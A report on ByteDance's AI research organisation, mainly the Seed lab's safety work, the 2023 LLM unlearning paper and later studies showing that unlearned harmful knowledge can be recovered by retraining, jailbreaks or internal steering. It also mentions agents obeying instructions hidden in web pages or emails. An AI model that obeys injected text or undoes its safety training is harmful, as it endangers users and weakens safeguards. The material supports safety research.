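That summer ByteDance also created AI Data and Safety, a first-level department of ByteDance as a whole, on the same level as Seed and Flow. Its head is Wang Yinglei, who previously ran TikTok's live-streaming business. Despite the department's name, nearly all the tasks that 凤凰网科技 lists are about data: setting standards, finding and buying material, cleaning it and checking its quality for all of ByteDance's large models. The boundary between this work and Pretrain Data's is unclear.

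### Did ByteDance halve its chat team?

On 23 September 2026 several outlets repeated a LatePost report that Doubao's general Session team would shrink by about half. This team of about 50 people worked on how the app handles conversations, including evaluating its answers. DoNews' *消息称豆包开始收缩对话团队* (2026) wrote that ByteDance would move some members to other teams, such as the one that earns money from Doubao, and lay off the rest. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) also put the cut at half. But a day later 字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026) said the same report predicted a cut of one third. LatePost may have revised its article in between.

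Liu Xing, who heads public relations for Doubao, denied the layoffs on 24 September. Liu wrote in a post, reported by 澎湃新闻 (2026), that the team had fewer than 50 members and that the change affected 11 of them. Three had left the company, and the others had moved with their work to the teams for shopping and office tasks. Eleven out of 50 is 22 per cent, well below both versions of LatePost's figure. But LatePost was describing a reduction still under way, so the final number could be higher than Liu's.

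The Session team belongs to Doubao's product organisation, so even a large cut there would not have been a cut to Seed. Within Seed, LatePost reported that Zhu's Product Posttrain-Chat department was also shrinking because the business needed less of its work, and that some of its staff had moved to Horizon RL and to Qin's department. It added that the person in charge of combining the conversation models had changed twice in a month. 字母榜 pointed out that Liu did not directly address any of this. The claim of a halved team looks exaggerated, but a move of people from chat to agents and reinforcement learning would match the structure Seed had adopted in August.

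### Engineers from Volcano Engine

In November 2026 Seed took in another group from elsewhere in ByteDance, the research and development team for Volcano Ark. Volcano Engine's customers use the Doubao models through this platform. An internal notice moved the team into a new second-level department called Seed Model-MaaS Infra, according to DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整* (2026). "MaaS" stands for "model as a service", which means running a model on the provider's own machines and charging customers to use it.

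Wu Di, the platform's head, kept his job and now reports to Xiang Liang in Seed. He also keeps Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, informed. The staff who sell the service and deliver it to customers stayed at Volcano Engine.

ByteDance's reasons are not public, but there is a practical case for the move. A model's design largely determines how much memory and computing each answer takes, so the people who run it for customers can save a lot of money by working with its designers early on. In the popular short history of the AI Lab, part of the lab ended up in Volcano Engine, but the best-documented transfer between that cloud business and ByteDance's model researchers was to the research side.

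## What became of the AI Lab's research lines and its safety work?

Seedance, the video generator ByteDance launched in June 2025, can be traced most clearly to the AI Lab. Zeng Yan, one of the leading people on the project, joined the lab as a new graduate in 2021, according to Leiphone. She worked with Zhang Xinsong and Li Hang on X-VLM, a model that matched text with whole images or single objects in them. She was later the lead author of the paper on PixelDance, which generated videos from a written description and images of the first and last frames. Providing both frames led to more movement in the videos because the model had to fill in the change between them.

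PixelDance and Seedance are both diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step until it becomes a video. The original PixelDance did this with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a coarse version and then rebuilds the detail. Seedance uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which cuts the video into small patches and calculates how they relate to one another. Transformers tend to keep improving as they grow, so the choice of model size mattered more after this change.

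The work also became more expensive. At a team dinner in late 2025, Zeng asked to train the next model with at least 200 billion parameters, according to a 36Kr report cited by Leiphone. Some colleagues worried about the cost and the risk of failure and thought 100 billion was safer. At the formal review, Wu Yonghui and Zhou Chang, who was in charge of visual generation, supported the larger size. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 and attracted a lot of attention, though Leiphone does not give the finished model's size.

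Less information is available about the robotics group. Its GR series of models is meant to let a robot take in its surroundings and follow instructions to pick up and move objects. Kong Tao, who had led the lab's robot research, left in 2025, and the group reportedly came under Zhou Chang in June 2026. Zhou is also reported to be leaving, and some of those reports say his new company will work on "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. If the reports of his departure are right, the group will soon need another head.

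A news aggregator placed AI for science under ByteDance vice president Yang Zhenyuan in 2026. This is weak evidence, and ByteDance Seed's *AI for Science* page still listed the group as a Seed team that September, though the page may have been out of date or the team may have moved under Yang without changing its name. The group was still hiring, with jobs in San Jose and Seattle for people finishing their doctorates in 2027. It has also continued the lab's work on quantum mechanics. In one 2025 paper, it calculated how water sits on a sheet of graphene, using simulations of up to 392 atoms. Its main recent product is Protenix, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules and designs new proteins.

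### Safety research at the lab

The Responsible AI team reportedly dates from 2021. ByteDance's products then depended mostly on recommendation, and its idea of responsible AI reflected this. In *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, an undated talk he gave as the lab's director, Li listed openness, accountability, fairness, privacy and security as the company's principles. His research examples were about whether recommendation algorithms could be explained and controlled, and whether they showed people a varied and fair selection.

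By 2023 the team was studying language models. That year it published *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey of how to evaluate whether a model behaves as people intend. According to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), the survey divides trustworthiness into seven categories: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability, social norms and robustness. Safety includes preventing illegal output and leaks of private information. Resistance to misuse concerns people who want to do harm with the model, while robustness concerns attacks on the model and data unlike its training data.

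### Teaching a model to forget

In the team's best-known paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (October 2023), Yao, Xu and Liu looked for a cheap way to stop a finished model from producing harmful answers, copyrighted text or false statements. The usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers that people prefer. RLHF requires good answers, which people often have to write. The new method needed only bad answers, which are much easier to collect because users report them and testers can provoke them.

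It uses two sets of text. One contains prompts with answers that the model should stop giving, such as a question about how to hurt people and a reply that names weapons. The other contains ordinary questions and answers. At each training step, the software changes the model's parameters, θ, according to this rule:

θ(new) = θ − ε₁∇L(forget) − ε₂∇L(random) − ε₃∇L(normal)

Each L is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The three ε values set how much each loss counts.

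L(forget) is the ordinary prediction loss on the bad answers with its sign reversed, so each training step makes those answers less likely instead of more likely. Researchers call this gradient ascent. It doesn't give the model a better answer, so L(random) trains the model to respond to the same prompts with unrelated but grammatical answers from the ordinary data. L(normal) penalises any difference between the model's predictions on ordinary prompts and those of the original model.

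The loss was a poor guide to when to stop. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the loss on the bad answers rose to about 60 after some 200 batches, which is very high, yet the model was still giving harmful answers. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches. By then, gradient ascent on its own had also ruined the model's answers to ordinary questions, which is why the method needs L(normal). Asked about obesity, for example, the model put China's population at more than 2 billion.

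Yao and colleagues tested the full method on three open models with 200 prompts of each kind. The table shows their results for OPT-1.3B. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers, so a low figure means the model mostly repeated itself.

| Version of OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers, prompts used in unlearning | Harmful answers, new prompts | Diversity, prompts used in unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
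| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 |
| After RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 |
| Unlearning without random answers | 1% | 3% | 0.118 |
| Unlearning with random answers | 6% | 7% | 0.832 |
| Unlearning with a stock refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 |

The effect carried over to harmful prompts that the model had not been trained on. On Llama 2, a larger model from Meta, the share of harmful answers to new prompts fell from 51.5 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. Unlearning took about 2 per cent as much computing time as RLHF.

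Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning could align a model better than RLHF, but this depends on a narrow idea of alignment. The version without random answers got its 1 per cent largely by producing blank space and gibberish, which are harmless but useless. The version with random answers did about as well as RLHF. The researchers acknowledged this, and argued that a developer with little money should stop the worst answers before trying to produce good ones. The stock refusal, "I can't assist it", looks like the most useful variant, since it was as safe as the gibberish and readable. The software that judged harmfulness had been trained on the same collection of data as the unlearning, which may have made all the results look slightly better than they were.

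The other two tests have a similar weakness. Yao and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on a Harry Potter book, after which it leaked the text in 81 per cent of extraction attempts. Unlearning cut this to 1 per cent or less, but the model then mostly completed the passages by repeating a single character. In the other test, false answers to trick questions fell from 49.5 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent, but the model only had to learn to recognise trick questions and stop answering them, which is much easier than learning the facts.

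### What later work found

Other researchers soon explained why gradient ascent is so destructive. In *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a model trained with gradient ascent alone quickly lost all its usefulness, and its forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse. Training on an ordinary loss slows down as the loss nears its minimum. A reversed loss can grow without limit, so training keeps changing the model just as strongly after it has stopped giving the unwanted answer. The paper proposed a loss whose effect weakens as forgetting proceeds. ByteDance's method included L(normal), a term to limit this damage, so the criticism applies more to gradient ascent than to the method as a whole.

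A harder problem is that the knowledge may remain in the model after unlearning. Li Hang and the three researchers who wrote the 2023 ByteDance paper joined researchers from several universities and IBM to review the field. Their review, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), cites studies that recovered "forgotten" information with a little retraining or with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. It calls for tests in which someone actively tries to recover the information. The 2023 paper included no such test for harmful answers.

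In May 2026, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* tested models that had unlearned facts about invented authors by training them on those facts again. Models that had unlearned the facts through gradient ascent or the 2024 replacement quickly recovered them. Models that had used the paper's own method resisted relearning better, though not as well as a new model trained without the facts.

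In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) recovered unlearned knowledge without retraining the models. They taught models facts about invented authors in one language, then made them unlearn some of these facts in another. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B learned the facts in Chinese and unlearned them in English, its average score on questions in Chinese did not fall. The researchers then found a single direction in the model's internal calculations that corresponded to the forgetting. Shifting the calculations in the opposite direction while the model answered restored 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Google's Gemma. Their main method taught the models to prefer "I don't know", so the study does not directly test ByteDance's recipe, but it is close to the stock-refusal variant.

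Suppression may be good enough to stop a chatbot from insulting people. It is much less reassuring for instructions on making a weapon, especially if anyone can download the model and retrain it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the field as in its early stages, with basic questions of definition and evaluation unsettled.

### The team inside Seed

After the merger the group became Seed Responsible AI. According to a ByteDance job advertisement, its task was to make models and agents more reliable, safe and trustworthy, and to help product teams with safety and ethics. Most of the research the team chose to display was about other subjects. In June 2026, ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI* featured PaSa, an agent that searches for academic papers, and listed papers on how models store and retrieve memories. One described training an agent to choose which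 parts of a long video stream to remember.

Some of this could help with safety, since a model is easier to control if you understand how its memory works. But none of the featured papers was about harmful behaviour. The team may have been studying harmful behaviour for products without publishing the work, or it may have shifted toward the general research on agents that the rest of Seed was doing. ByteDance also had people working on safety elsewhere. An undated job advertisement, *Model Safety Analyst*, was for a post in Seed Global Data.

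### The Alignment & Preparedness department

On 13 October 2026 the state-backed newspaper The Paper reported on an internal email announcing a new department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin was to lead it and report to Wu, and the Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team would join it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The move put the last of the AI Lab's safety group in a department with a much more specific job.

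"Alignment" here means keeping a model's behaviour within human intentions and safety limits. "Preparedness" means getting ready for dangers that may appear as models become more capable, including the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks named in the email. The department will write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, test the results, build safeguards and watch for problems after release.

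The email emphasised agents in particular. Zheng Jiayi (2026), in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, connected this with Seed2.1, a model released that June that can handle files, use software tools and write and run code. An agent that misunderstands a request may do more harm than a chatbot would, for example by deleting a file. It may also follow instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or an email. In May, Chinese regulators had published guidance that agents may not exceed what the user has authorised and that users keep the final say over decisions. The new department's tasks overlap with this guidance, but Zheng thought that regulation alone did not explain why it was set up.

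Seed followed the announcement with a recruitment post on 14 October. It wanted to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). They would make up about 1 per cent of Seed's estimated staff of 1,000, but they would join people from the older teams, whose number is unknown.

Several outlets repeated the claim that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a separate department for safety and alignment. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) and AsiaOne both credited it to The Paper, so it has one source. DoNews, which carried the fullest version of the report, gave as the reason that Chinese model teams have mostly left safety to their companies' general compliance systems, but it did not name the laboratories that The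 Paper had compared. The claim also depends heavily on the word "separate", since Seed already had a safety team. AsiaOne's own description, a "rare public disclosure" by a major Chinese developer, is easier to defend.

The department is also easy to confuse with AI Data and Safety, the company-wide department under Wang Yinglei that the press reported in August. According to TechNode, Wang's department grew out of a global data team set up in 2023, which had served TikTok, Seed and Dola, the overseas version of Doubao. If that team was the one that advertised for a model safety analyst, it was already testing models as well as supplying their data, which may explain the "safety" in the department's name. Yan's department, however, is responsible for training models to behave safely.

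### Can the department delay a release?

Seed promised the new team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Safety researchers need a lot of computing to train and test large models, and in most companies they compete for it with teams that have a product to ship. A team of this size could hardly use as much as the one that trains the main model, so "comparable" could mean the same amount for each researcher or the same priority in the queue. Nobody outside ByteDance can tell yet whether the company has kept the promise.

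Zheng's more basic objection was that ByteDance has not said whether the department takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. A team with plenty of chips can still have its warnings ignored. For comparison, Zheng pointed to the American company Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability levels in advance and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

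Reporting to Wu helps the department because he can order the other teams to act on its findings. But he is also responsible for releasing Seed's models, so when safety conflicts with a deadline, he will have to decide against one of his own departments. A published rule would make it harder to give way under pressure, and outsiders would notice if ByteDance broke it.

Seed had added a "Transparency" page to its website by September, but in October Zheng still thought ByteDance needed to explain which models its safety tests cover and how the results affect a launch. Published safety scores are easier to find than such rules. NVIDIA hosts a model card for Seed-OSS-36B, a language model that anyone can download. The card gives a score of 75.6 on AIR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses requests that laws or company policies forbid, and mentions data filtering and safety training in general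 terms. An average score doesn't show which kinds of dangerous request the model complied with, and a model that refuses requests in a chat may still act unsafely as an agent.

The European Open Source AI Index assessed the same model, Seed-OSS, for openness and found that ByteDance had released its parameters and the code for running it, but not the training data or training code. Outsiders can therefore run their own safety tests on Seed-OSS, though they cannot check how it was trained or on what data. They have less access to the models behind Doubao, which had 382 million active users in June 2026, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Zheng. Seed says that it will seek independent testing and work with universities, which could tell outsiders more about those models if it publishes the results.
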